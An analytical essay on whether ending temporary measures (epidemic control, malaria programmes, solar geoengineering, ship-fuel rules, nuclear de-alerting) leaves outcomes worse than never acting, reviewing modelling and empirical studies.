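The simplest plan was a month of control every year when transmission was highest. It prevented the first year's outbreak, but the outbreaks between control periods soon grew larger than any before the programme, and a still larger one followed the last control period. Another plan was to apply a month of control whenever 200 of the million people were infected. This kept infections lower while it lasted, but the number of susceptible people kept growing, so infections reached the threshold more and more often, and all twelve months of control were used up within four years. The outbreak that followed was larger than the one after the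 yearly plan.

For the most sophisticated plan, a computer simulated every possible start date over the coming year and chose the one with the smallest later excess. The resulting plan used its first three months of control in quick succession and placed the rest just after outbreaks had peaked, when control had the least effect. This nearly removed the divorce effect, but large outbreaks still occurred every year, so the control was hardly worth its cost.

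The failure occurs because each infection that a non-immunising measure prevents leaves one more susceptible person, so a plan can avoid the build-up only by preventing few infections. Vaccination does not have this drawback. When half of newborns were vaccinated for a year and the programme then stopped, outbreaks rose above the usual level, but never enough to bring the total above the baseline.

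Officials can still choose when to end a control, and the date affects the highest ratio reached. In a seasonal run with R0 = 10, that ratio was about 1.7 when a one-year control ended on day 515 and about 1.4 when it ended on day 700. The best time to stop was shortly after the yearly peak in transmission, since the infection then had to grow from low numbers through the unfavourable months. Imported cases also help by setting off the outbreak before the pool of susceptible people has grown very large, but removing the excess altogether would take about as many infected visitors as the population normally has infected residents.

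### What "immunity debt" means

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the argument about lost immunity became popularly known as "immunity debt". Robert Cohen and colleagues, a group of French paediatricians, warned of such a debt in 2021. They attributed it to a lack of immune stimulation while few microbes were circulating and to missed vaccinations. The phrase has since been used for two different claims.

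The *population claim* is about numbers of people. At any date, the debt for a given infection is the number of people susceptible to it minus the number who would have been susceptible without the measure. In the simplest model, this quantity is tied to the number of infections averted. Someone who avoids infection stays susceptible until they either catch it or die of something else. If *D* is the debt, *A* the number of infections averted so far and μ the yearly death rate, then

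*A*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) + μ × (the sum of *D* over all the years up to *t*).

Since μ is small, the debt is at first almost equal to *A*, the infections averted. One later infection for each infection averted clears the debt and returns the total to its baseline. The total can exceed the baseline only if *A* becomes negative, which requires the susceptible pool to overshoot and fall below its own baseline.

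The *individual claim* is that exposure to fewer microbes weakens a person's immune system, so that the person becomes more seriously ill from the next infection, whatever it is. This is a claim about physiology, so counting susceptible people cannot establish it. If it were true, individual cases should have become more severe, even for infections whose spread was never interrupted.

Reicherz and colleagues (2022) compared blood samples taken from women and babies in British Columbia before and after a year with almost no respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in babies. Antibodies against RSV had declined. Individuals had lost protection against one virus that they would normally have met again, which the population claim already covers as waning immunity. This loss doesn't imply that their immune systems had become worse at dealing with anything else.

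The evidence on severity doesn't favour the individual claim either. When the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* returned to Denmark, Dungu and colleagues (2024) found that about three times as many children were hospitalised with it as before the pandemic, but their illness was no more severe, as would be expected if the pool of susceptible children had grown.

A competing explanation is that COVID-19 damages people's immune defences, so other infections would have surged even if nobody had kept their distance. This cannot explain New Zealand's large RSV outbreak in the winter of 2021, because hardly anyone there had caught COVID-19. Laboratories confirmed almost 1,000 RSV cases in five weeks, compared with about 1,700 in a whole winter season in earlier years. Immune damage from COVID-19 could still have contributed to later surges elsewhere.

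### The natural experiment of 2020–2023

Hollingsworth and colleagues predicted in 2020 that the pandemic would provide a test of rebound. Masks, distancing and school closures were meant to slow one virus but also slowed many others, including endemic infections that had been close to their usual balance. After the measures ended, the total number of these infections should have risen above what it would have been without the measures.

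*Collateral effects of COVID-19 pandemic control on the US infectious disease landscape* (Brett and Rohani, 2025) is the most complete test so far. It uses American data on 24 diseases, 22 from the national notifiable disease system, and influenza A and B from laboratory reports. For each disease in each state, Brett and Rohani fitted a statistical model to about six years of data before March 2020 and projected the trend and seasonal pattern forwards, as if there had been no pandemic. They kept 298 combinations of state and disease, roughly a quarter of those possible, in which the model reproduced the earlier data well enough.

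Their main measure is the percentage by which total notifications since March 2020 differ from the projected total. This is equivalent to relative cumulative incidence, except that it counts notifications instead of infections. A net impact of −20% corresponds to a ratio of 0.8, and a divorce effect would appear as a positive number.

Diseases that spread through the air, including influenza, whooping cough (pertussis), mumps and chickenpox, were disrupted most. In New York, notifications for the rest of 2020 were about 82% below the projection for influenza A, 77% below for whooping cough, 46% below for shigellosis, a bacterial gut infection, and 1% below for gonorrhoea. Sexually transmitted infections had been rising before 2020 and then stopped, which Brett and Rohani cannot explain.

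By the end of 2023, reported cases of most diseases had returned to about their projected yearly level, but the rebound had not offset the earlier shortfall. The median net impact was still below zero for airborne diseases other than influenza, sexually transmitted diseases, and diseases caught from animals, ticks or the environment. This suggests that the measures had prevented more reported cases than the rebound had added.

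Influenza A is the main exception. Its rebound in 2022 and 2023 pushed total notifications above the projection in some states, most clearly South Dakota, Hawaii and Nebraska. Other states, such as Michigan and Louisiana, had smaller seasons than expected. The upper end of the range across states exceeded 400% in both years. At the start of 2024, influenza B was still below its projected total in every state except Mississippi and South Carolina.

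Brett and Rohani's simple transmission model suggests why diseases returned at different speeds. Cases grow quickly when the interval between successive infections is short, and susceptible people accumulate quickly when immunity is brief. Influenza has both properties. In their simulations, the net impact on influenza returned to within 10% of zero after one or two years, with large chance variations. For whooping cough this took about four years, and the net impact then oscillated, as in Hollingsworth and colleagues' model. Across all simulated scenarios, the effect was unlikely to last more than about six years.

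The end of 2023 is an awkward date at which to stop because it is less than four years after the start of the pandemic, and in these simulations the whooping cough shortfall has not yet closed by then. A deficit at that date is evidence against an early excess, but it does not rule out a later one.

The analysis has other limits, most of which Brett and Rohani acknowledge. Notifications depend on who visits a doctor and which tests the doctor orders. They argue that reporting did not collapse in general, because reports of sexually transmitted infections held up in 2020, but they cannot exclude gaps for particular diseases. Since then, laboratories have adopted tests that detect many microbes at once and find cases doctors used to miss. The projection also assumes that earlier trends would have continued. Diseases with years between outbreaks, such as mumps, often failed the check for a good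 fit, and a late rebound would be hardest to recognise in these diseases.

The comparison is also with a world that had no pandemic, so the measured effect includes people staying at home out of fear, the collapse of international travel and possible interference between viruses, as well as the official rules. Brett and Rohani conclude that lockdowns, judged by infectious disease notifications alone, were beneficial for health. Their regression supports this only weakly. The regression compared the differences between states with how strict each state's rules had been, and the only clear association was between school closures and airborne diseases in 2021.

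### Whooping cough, RSV and Mycoplasma since then

Whooping cough rebounded strongly in the United States after the period covered by Brett and Rohani's data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted about 18,600 cases in 2019, about 18,000 in 2020 through 2023 combined, about 35,000 in 2024 and, provisionally, about 28,000 in 2025. Many reports presented the 2024 count, nearly double that of 2019, as a consequence of lockdown.

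There was a rebound in speed and in yearly level, but no excess in total cases by the end of 2025. If every year had been like 2019, there would have been about 112,000 cases from 2020 to 2025. The actual total was about 81,000, a relative cumulative incidence of roughly 0.7. Whooping cough also has large outbreaks every few years anyway, with about 48,000 cases in 2012. The baseline is crude, and better tests and declining childhood vaccination probably both raised the recent counts, so correcting for them would further reduce the rebound attributable to lost immunity.

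RSV is not among Brett and Rohani's 24 diseases. In the winter of 2022–23 it peaked early in the United States and coincided with influenza and COVID-19, which newspapers called the "tripledemic". We cannot tell from later winters whether an immunity debt remained, because doctors began protecting babies with a new antibody injection and a new vaccine for pregnant women. Patton and colleagues (2025), writing for the CDC, found that hospital admissions for RSV among babies under eight months in the winter of 2024–25 were 28% lower than before the pandemic in one surveillance network and 43% lower in another. An immunising measure had arrived while the infection was coming back, as modellers recommend.

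*Mycoplasma pneumoniae* took longest to return. It spreads slowly, with one to three weeks between exposure and illness, and in many countries it remained rare until the second half of 2023, long after most restrictions had ended. In the United States the wave came in 2024. A CDC study of 42 children's hospitals, published in 2025, found the bacterium in about half of the children admitted with pneumonia at the peak in July. The delay is consistent with Brett and Rohani's finding that slowly spreading infections return late. Doctors in most countries do not have to report it, so there is no reliable total to compare with a baseline.

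### Malaria after control weakens

Malaria has the longest record of control programmes that stopped. Its latent stock is more complicated than that of measles or influenza because immunity to malaria is partial and comes from repeated infections. Adults in places with heavy transmission often carry the parasite with few symptoms, but they lose much of this protection after some years without exposure. A successful programme of bed nets and spraying therefore leaves a growing number of people who would fall seriously ill if it stopped. Mosquitoes and some infected people also remain, so transmission can start again.

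In the systematic review *Malaria resurgence* (2012), Justin Cohen and colleagues found 75 occasions on which malaria returned after successful control, in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. The original reports attributed 68 of the 75 at least partly to a weakening of the control programme, most often for lack of money (39 cases). They cited conditions more favourable to transmission in 44 and resistance to drugs or insecticides in 24. The categories overlap because a resurgence can have several causes.

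The review is strong evidence that malaria comes back, but weak evidence of how often, because it collected resurgences and left out programmes that ended without one. It defines a resurgence as a rise from the low point reached under control. Such a rise could be resumption, catch-up or excess rebound, so the review does not show that people were worse off than if nobody had ever sprayed.

Sri Lanka is the best-known example. In 1946, around the time the country began spraying houses with DDT, clinics recorded about 2.8 million cases of malaria. In 1963 they recorded 17. The government then stopped most of the spraying, and surveillance was too thin to catch the infection's return. In 1969, the worst year of the resurgence, there were more than half a million confirmed cases. That was a disastrous rise from 1963 but still a small fraction of the 1946 total, even though the population had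 almost doubled. The 1946 and 1969 totals are not strictly comparable, because doctors in the 1940s often diagnosed malaria from fever alone. Sri Lanka resumed malaria control, and the World Health Organization certified it free of the disease in 2016.

### What has been measured since the aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the US government paused foreign aid, and in March it announced that it was cancelling 83% of the programmes of its development agency, USAID, according to *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*, a study of health facilities in Zambia. Other donors also cut back, and total health aid fell by an estimated 22% that year. An analysis cited in CIDRAP News' *‘We are worried’* found that about 80% of USAID's malaria awards ended. *African leaders and regional institutions*, a commentary on the cuts, describes a proposal to reduce the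 US President's Malaria Initiative by 45% in 2026, but CIDRAP News reports that the initiative's budget stayed level at $795 million.

The question here differs from the one about Sri Lanka. Measuring the harm from the cuts requires comparing malaria now with malaria if the money had continued. Showing an excess rebound would require comparing malaria now with malaria if the programmes had never existed. Nearly all the reporting is about the harm from the cuts, and its figures don't show whether aid was a mistake in the first place.

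Large parts of the response held up. The Global Fund, an international body that finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, supplied 162 million insecticide-treated nets in 2024 (The Global Fund, 2025) and 196 million in 2025 (TimesLIVE, *Aid cuts threaten disease prevention progress, warns Global Fund chief*, 2026). Countries hand out nets in campaigns every few years, so the rise may reflect their timing more than resilience. Malaria cases treated fell from 173 million to 167 million (Radio Generation, *Donor retreat puts Kenya’s HIV, TB and malaria gains under pressure*). For HIV, 1.3 million more people received treatment but 300,000 fewer received preventive drugs. Peter Sands, the Global Fund's head, said in September 2026 that it was too early to assess the effect on infections and deaths.

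National counts of malaria have moved in both directions:

| Country | Period | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | First 15 weeks of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 17,539, then 36,421, then 65,399 | 34, then 85, then 174 |
| Mozambique | 2024 and 2025 | 8.03 million, then 9.46 million | 358, then 496 |
| Burkina Faso | 2024 and 2025 | Down 32%, to about 7.3 million | About 3,500, then just under 2,000 |
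| Malawi | First half of 2025 and of 2026 | About 2.4 million, then 1.8 million | – |

The Zimbabwean figures come from the health ministry and are reported in Save the Children's *Aid cuts threaten Zimbabwe’s malaria gains, with cases and deaths surging* (2026). Save the Children was a partner in the American-funded programme that closed, and it reports shortages of nets, late spraying and weaker surveillance since then. Its explanation is plausible for 2026 but less so for the first doubling, because by mid-April 2025 the cuts were less than three months old, and Zimbabwe sprays houses in the last months of the year, before the rains. The comparison also starts from a year with unusually few cases. Cases fell by 77% from 2023 to 2024, a year of severe drought in southern Africa, which leaves mosquitoes few places to breed. Heavy rain followed, which Save the Children names as a contributing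 cause.

Neighbouring countries had similar weather. Semafor's *Malaria surges in parts of southern Africa* also lists new outbreaks in Botswana, Eswatini and Namibia, and quotes a health-policy specialist who points to heat and extreme weather. Mozambique's cases rose by 18% in 2025, but official statistics in *Mortalidade infantil recuou em Moçambique enquanto malária afetou 9,4 milhões em 2025*, from the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, show that they remained well below the 13.2 million of 2023.

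The reported falls in malaria call for the same caution. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) carries a statement by Malaria Consortium, a charity that works on the programme it praises. In allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026), the head of the national programme credits the drop to net distribution in 2024 and 2025. Both cases show that malaria did not rise everywhere after the cuts. In Malawi, though, the nets may still have been protecting people who will need new ones in a year or two.

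Deaths may rise sooner than cases, because a shortage of medicines can kill people without any build-up of susceptible people. In Zimbabwe, deaths per thousand reported cases rose from 1.9 to 2.3 and then to 2.7. In Mozambique, the share of severe cases that ended in death rose from 0.54% to 0.67%. At some clinics in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the malaria death rate in January 2026 was three times that of a year earlier, according to a doctor interviewed by CIDRAP News, who blames shortages of medicines that USAID used to supply. Restoring the supply would quickly reverse this loss of protection. A rebound in transmission, if it comes, will take longer to appear and longer to reverse. There are early signs of one in northern Zambia, where a clinical researcher told CIDRAP News that hospital admissions had risen since indoor spraying stopped, though he gave no figures.

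Global totals cannot yet settle the question. WHO estimates that there were 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, about 9 million more cases than in 2023, according to TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*. That rise came before the cuts. An allAfrica article for World Malaria Day gives the same total for 2024 but 263 million cases for 2023, which makes the rise look twice as large. WHO probably raised its 2023 estimate later, by about as much as cases rose between the two years. The article also reports that at least 21 countries have cancelled or reduced malaria activities such as surveillance. Where clinics test and report less, recorded cases can fall while infections rise.

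Most of the alarming numbers in circulation are projections. The African Leaders Malaria Alliance, quoted in Zawya's *Declining funding undermines Africa’s vision to eliminate malaria*, expects a 30% cut in funding to cause 146 million additional cases and 397,000 additional deaths by 2030. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* projects about 14 million additional deaths from all causes by the same year if USAID's funding ends. Sands (2025), in *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, predicted that the figures for 2025 would "most likely show even more cases and deaths". These forecasts may prove right, and past resurgences are a good reason to take them seriously. Testing them will require counts over several rainy and dry years from countries that have kept enough surveillance to produce them.

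## Sudden warming when solar geoengineering stops

Insecticide and lockdowns leave people without immunity they would otherwise have acquired. Solar geoengineering does not similarly add to its latent stock, the greenhouse gas in the air. The gas builds up at the same rate with or without geoengineering, unless governments cut emissions less because the planet seems cool enough. When geoengineering stops, the temperature should therefore catch up with the no-measure baseline in about a decade.

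### Why the warming returns

Nobody has deliberately cooled the planet. The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or fine particles above the weather to form a thin reflective haze. The haze would lower the temperature, but greenhouse gases would go on trapping heat. Much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries, while the haze would fall out within a year or two unless aircraft kept renewing it.

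*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) estimates how quickly the cooling would fade. After large volcanic eruptions, stratospheric aerosol falls to about 37% of its previous amount each year. At that rate, 92% would remain a month after aerosol injections stopped, and it would take more than eight months to fall by half. Warming would lag behind the loss of aerosol because the oceans warm slowly. In simulations where carbon dioxide quadruples instantly, about a quarter of the eventual warming occurs within a year, half within ten years and three-quarters within a century.

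Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 1 °C over 50 years, and geoengineering cancels all of that warming. Geoengineering then stops, and ten years later the temperature reaches what it would have been without geoengineering. The planet warms by 1.2 °C in those ten years, because greenhouse gases keep accumulating.

| Period | Warming per year without geoengineering | Warming per year with geoengineering that stops in year 50 |
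|---|---|---|
| Years 0–50 | 0.02 °C | None |
| Years 50–60 | 0.02 °C | 0.12 °C |
| After year 60 | 0.02 °C | 0.02 °C |

When geoengineering stops, the 1 °C of warming it had masked returns at 0.1 °C a year, five times the baseline rate of 0.02 °C a year. Continuing emissions raise the total to six times the baseline rate. The geoengineered world is worse than the baseline only in how fast it warms, just as the frozen quantity is worse only in how fast it changes while catching up.

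### Eleven models of an abrupt stop

Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management (termination effect)*, compared eleven climate models in an experiment from the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), in which research groups run the same scenario on different models. Carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and for the first 50 years the simulated sun gradually dims to offset the warming. The sun then abruptly returns to full strength, and the run continues for another 20 years. A second run of each model, with the same carbon dioxide but no dimming, is the no-measure baseline.

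By year 50, the baseline without dimming was 1.33 °C warmer than the preindustrial climate and the simulation with dimming was 0.12 °C warmer, so dimming was offsetting about 1.2 °C of warming. After dimming ended, the temperature gap between the two shrank to 37% of its size in 6.3 years on average, which implies that about a fifth of it was left after ten years. In that first decade, the planet warmed 4.1 times as fast as it did on average over the 70-year baseline, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7 times. The Arctic warmed by about 2.4 °C per decade, compared with 0.7 °C per decade in the baseline.

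In the last ten years of the experiment, ten of the eleven models were still below their baselines, and the eleventh was a negligible 0.05 °C above. On average, the eleven were about 0.2 °C below. Jones and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the oceans, which had absorbed less heat during the 50 cool years.

Global average rainfall also rebounded, increasing 6.9 times as fast as in the baseline. But the models tended to agree that rainfall would decrease around the Caribbean, the Mediterranean and northern South America, which would also be heating rapidly. They did not agree on whether plants would grow more or less.

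The scenario is severe, because the dimming offsets all the warming and then ends overnight. A haze would take time to clear, but this makes only a modest difference. In one of the models, the gap shrank to 37% of its initial size in 6.4 years when the sun brightened at once and in 8.3 years when a simulated aerosol layer had to fall out first.

The experiment could hardly have shown an overshoot, since both runs contain the same carbon dioxide. Jones and colleagues mention the worry that governments would do little to cut emissions once geoengineering hid the warming. If 50 years of such neglect added 0.2 °C of warming, the world after the stop would end up 0.2 °C hotter than if geoengineering had never begun, an excess rebound when measured by peak. A climate model cannot estimate how likely governments are to behave this way. A change that cannot easily be reversed could also cause an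 overshoot. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* lists a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation and the release of carbon from permafrost among the possible consequences of a sudden stop. The baseline carries these risks too, because it reaches the same temperature, so the stop would add to them only if the speed of warming itself matters.

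### Can species keep up?

The speed of warming very probably does matter for wildlife. Ecologists measure it as *climate velocity*, the number of kilometres a year a species would have to travel to stay at the same temperature. They have calculated it for another GeoMIP experiment, in which aircraft put five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere every year from 2020 and stop in 2070. Each year's injection is about a quarter of what the volcano Pinatubo released in 1991. The baseline is a moderate warming scenario with the same greenhouse gas emissions but no injections.

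In the ten years after solar geoengineering stopped, the median climate velocity would be 10.4 km a year on land and 12.8 km a year in the ocean. According to SRM360's 2026 explainer *What Is Termination Shock?*, species would on average have to migrate almost three times as fast as in the baseline. Animals have moved about 1.7 km a year in response to recent warming. In the regions richest in mammals, the climate would move faster than 93% of the sampled mammal species typically spread.

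Ten-year trends are more erratic than 60-year ones, which could explain part of that threefold difference, so the ecologists also compared the decade after the stop with individual baseline decades. The velocity after the stop was still higher than in about 90% of baseline decades on land and 95% at sea.

According to the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, we now know that a sudden stop would be more dangerous for biodiversity than never starting. This is well supported for climate velocity, the speed at which species must move to stay in the same climate, in the decade after the stop. It is not established for the number of species lost over the whole period, because nobody counted extinctions in both scenarios, and 50 cooler years would have helped heat-stressed species such as corals. There is still good reason to suspect that a sudden stop would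 cause more extinctions. A species that can spread 5 km a year can keep up with the baseline velocity of about 4 km a year on land, but not with 10 km a year after a stop. By the time temperatures in the two scenarios meet, the climate has moved about the same distance in both, so the difference in extinctions depends on how many populations can survive in the wrong climate while they catch up.

### Three premises

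Researchers call this rapid warming a *termination shock*. Critics argue that the world should never start geoengineering, because it would then have to maintain it for centuries or suffer the shock. This argument holds only if the deployment is large, stops abruptly, and is not restarted in time. Parker and Irvine agree that a shock would do great damage, but think this combination is unlikely.

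*The deployment is large.* Parker and Irvine adopt a proposed limit of 0.2 °C of additional warming per decade, the fastest warming expected under strong emissions cuts. Since about half of the eventual warming arrives within a decade, a deployment with an eventual cooling effect of 0.4 °C could stop suddenly without exceeding the limit. The threshold is lower if it counts only the warming that geoengineering has offset so far. In the GeoMIP models, about four-fifths of that warming returned within ten years, which would put the threshold nearer 0.25 °C. A modest deployment avoids the problem in either case, but it is less clear whether governments would keep it modest. In SRM360's example, geoengineering holds warming at 1.5 °C while the baseline climbs towards 3.5 °C by 2100, which puts the deployment far over the threshold.

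Solar geoengineering could stop abruptly if its aircraft were disabled or if governments chose to end it. Cooling of this size would need hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields, so a bomb or an earthquake would disable only part of the fleet. A cyberattack might disable all of it. Governments would have to prefer an immediate stop to switching to a different aerosol or phasing out the cooling gradually. Parker and Irvine compare governments that want to stop to opponents of a nuclear power station, who would want it decommissioned safely rather than allowed to melt down.

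Sudden warming would occur only if nobody restarted the flights in time, and most of Parker and Irvine's replies address this condition. The haze fades slowly and the oceans respond slowly, which leaves at least several months to act. Any capable country that kept spare aircraft could resume the flights. SRM360 reports a simulation in which a one-year interruption lost only 20% of the cooling, which soon recovered. Opponents who wanted a permanent stop would have to impose it on every country able to resume the flights. Parker and Irvine also expect a strong motive to resume, since everyone would know the consequences of stopping.

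They argue that cost would hardly ever be an obstacle. On a high estimate, a large programme costs $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. The combined output of the world's twenty largest economies would have to fall by more than 90% before the first year's bill exceeded 1% of what was left. By comparison, the Second World War reduced European output by 21%.

Parker and Irvine do not claim that anyone would build such a robust system, and they note that fewer countries could help if the technology proved expensive. They also acknowledge that if several states can keep geoengineering going, no country can end it alone, not even a poor one that loses its rains because of it.

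### Would states do what they can afford?

McSweeney (2018) reports in *Solar geoengineering* that several climate scientists and policy specialists had doubts about Parker and Irvine's paper when it appeared. Parker and Irvine assume that leaders need only avoid "wanton irrationality". Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, replied that "unreasonable policy decisions are made all the time". Anthony Jones of the University of Exeter pointed out that the paper omits the case in which one country or a small group goes ahead without international consent and is therefore more likely to have to stop early.

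The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, also at Exeter, gives the fullest reply. Her paper *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* argues that the proposed safeguards depend on states trusting one another for decades. Spreading the work around the world protects it only if each site can do the whole job. If China builds the drones, Russia the nozzles and Canada the monitoring equipment, losing any one of them stops the whole programme. A complete second system would fix that, but it would double both the cost and the coordination needed. Aircraft, supply chains and private contractors are also harder to guard than a power station, which stays in one place.

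McKinnon further argues that backup hardware could make a shock more likely. A country with its own system could take control of the global climate by sabotaging everyone else's, so states would race to build systems and have reasons to attack one another's. But the saboteur would gain control only by resuming the flights, which would prevent the shock. A shock would follow if the rivals disabled one another's systems or the winner restarted too late. Either could happen in a war, but would require more than the incentive she describes.

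Her objection about cost is stronger. States have failed for decades to make emissions cuts they could easily afford, so the low cost of resuming is weak evidence that they would do it. Parker and Irvine could answer that a termination shock would hurt within a few years, whereas the benefits of cutting emissions are slow and go mostly to others. That difference is real, but nobody has tested whether it would lead states to resume a programme of this kind.

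McKinnon holds that, even if distrust is not certain, we may not assume cooperation when a mistake would be catastrophic, would harm people who had no part in the decision, and could happen through a mechanism we already understand. She therefore thinks planning should start from the worst case. Parker and Irvine think worst cases alone cannot guide policy, because a risk depends on likelihood as well as damage. McKinnon accepts that likelihood matters but thinks we only need to know that the danger is above some minimum. The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof, so better climate models will not settle it.

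### A disaster that also ends the cooling

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, focus on events that could stop the flights and keep countries from resuming them. They call the danger a *latent risk* because it stays dormant until another disaster sets it off. Their clearest example is a solar storm on the scale of the Carrington Event of 1859. It could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics around the world at once, and repairs could take months or years, longer than the buffer. Spare aircraft would be little help if the same storm disabled them.

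Published estimates of the chance of such a storm over the next decade or so range from 0.46% to 20.3%. Tang and Kemp cite a modeled chance of 0.9% a year for an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. At that rate, the cumulative chance over 50 years of geoengineering would be about 36%, although some countries capable of it might still have working aircraft after such a war. Smoke from burning cities would first add to the cooling from geoengineering, and the warming would follow as the smoke and the haze cleared.

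Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would act sensibly after a disaster. They note that three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have cost $18–120 billion and brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion, yet production remained far too low during the pandemic. But they concede that only the greatest disasters and the largest deployments are a concern. Parker and Irvine had already accepted that a global catastrophe could stop everyone, so here the two papers disagree mainly about how likely such a catastrophe is.

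In a 2013 paper, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe". In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, a war or an epidemic ends the geoengineering, and the rapid warming then hits a population that the first disaster has already weakened. According to a summary at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, they propose that society should deploy geoengineering if climate change alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe than the double catastrophe is, and should otherwise refrain. This test counts only global catastrophes, so it leaves out any lesser harm that cooling might prevent.

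Suppose climate change alone had a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and there were a 20% chance of some other disaster halting the flights for years. Deployment would then pass the test only if the sudden warming turned fewer than one in four such disasters into a global catastrophe. Nobody knows this probability. According to Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, a popular account of the paper, it depends on how the first disaster affects people's ability to endure rapid warming. Without geoengineering, the disaster would strike a world that was already hot but had had decades to adapt, so only the additional danger from the sudden change counts against geoengineering.

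### Ship fuel since 2020

Cleaner ship fuel is now unintentionally unmasking some warming. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% to protect people's health, and sulphur emissions over the open ocean fell by about 80%. Particles from ship exhaust had been accidentally slowing global warming by reflecting sunlight and brightening low clouds. These particles last only days in the lower atmosphere, so their cooling effect fades faster than it would if stratospheric geoengineering stopped.

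Researchers express the effect as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). Quadrupling carbon dioxide produces about 7.4 W/m². In *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, Jordan and Henry use a British climate model to estimate the effect of the fuel rule at 0.139 W/m², mostly through changes in clouds. In their model, the rule brings future warming forward by up to three years. Another British model gives 0.13 W/m² and an average warming of 0.04 °C over 2020–2049.

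A widely reported 2024 paper gave a higher figure, 0.2 W/m², and described the rule as an inadvertent termination shock that could at least double the rate of warming in the 2020s. That figure is an average over the ocean only. The global average is about 0.14 W/m², which a scientist called consistent with other estimates in comments collected by the Science Media Centre. The projected warming is more doubtful because the calculation started from temperatures observed in 2020, which already included some of the effect. It therefore probably counted part of the warming twice when it matched the heat of 2023.

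The Clean Air Fund gives a range of 0.08 to 0.5 W/m² across published estimates. It also cites work from 2025 led by the climate scientist James Hansen, which suggests that the rule may have contributed to the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024. A common central estimate is that each W/m² eventually warms the planet by about 0.8 °C. If half of that arrives within a decade, the published range implies the following:

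| Forcing | Eventual warming | Warming within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 W/m² | 0.06 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 0.14 W/m² | 0.11 °C | 0.06 °C |
| 0.5 W/m² | 0.4 °C | 0.2 °C |

On most estimates, the rule is well below Parker and Irvine's threshold for a termination shock. Only the highest estimate reaches it.

Observations have not narrowed the range much. The 2025 paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues is titled *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation is large but hard to detect*, and clouds do vary a great deal from year to year even without ships. *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* (Smith, Henry and colleagues), a preprint from May 2026, challenges the agreement among models. Most models estimate about 0.1 W/m², but they make similar assumptions about how sulphate particles form in ship exhaust plumes, so they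 may share an error. Henry also co-authored the earlier British estimate. In a review that June, the cloud physicist Robert Wood called the preprint useful but described its finding more cautiously than its title does, saying that existing studies may be underestimating the effect.

The rule requiring cleaner ship fuel has made the planet warmer than it would have been if ships had kept burning dirty fuel. Even if this effect is large, the planet is no warmer than it would be if ships had always burned clean fuel.

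## The re-alerting race objection to de-alerted nuclear forces

Leaders who had taken their nuclear missiles off alert would end that measure on purpose, most likely during a confrontation with the rival the missiles are there to deter, whereas solar geoengineering would probably stop suddenly only if something went badly wrong. Critics say the rush back to readiness could itself start a nuclear war. This is a claim of excess rebound, meaning that the risk of war would be higher than in the no-measure baseline, which is the same crisis between two states that had kept their missiles on alert all along.

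A weapon's *alert status* is how soon its crew could launch it after receiving an order. Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, writes in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) that late in the Cold War, crews could launch about 90% of American land-based missiles within three minutes of a valid order. Nearly two decades after the Cold War, Bruce Blair estimated in *De-alerting Strategic Forces* that the United States and Russia still kept about a third of their strategic weapons ready for launch. *De-alerting* means making reversible changes that lengthen the time needed to launch. For example, technicians might set safety switches inside the silos, which takes hours to undo across a whole force, or store the warheads away from the missiles, which takes days or weeks.

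*Launch on warning* means firing after sensors indicate an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. Ford distinguishes having this option from having a policy of using it. Both countries keep the option, but neither has declared it as policy. Blair doubts that the distinction would matter after a real warning. He argues that an attack would wreck the headquarters and communications needed to order a reply, so leaders would feel they had to fire while they still could.

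The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate afterwards, which requires *survivable* forces, meaning weapons that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike. Submarines at sea are the main example. A confrontation has *crisis stability* if neither side thinks it would do better by striking first, even when frightened.

### Ten minutes to decide

American leaders would have about 20 minutes between the first briefing on a Russian missile attack and the impact of the warheads, according to figures from Blair that Ford cites. Sending the order and firing American missiles takes five to ten of those minutes, which leaves perhaps ten for the decision. An attack from a submarine near the coast would leave less time.

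Warning systems have produced false alarms. In 1979 a training tape made American computers display a large Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and President Yeltsin opened the briefcase he would have used to authorise a launch. De-alerting would make it physically impossible to fire within the warning time, so leaders would learn whether an alarm was real by whether any warheads exploded. De-alerting would also make it harder for a rogue officer or a hacker to launch a missile.

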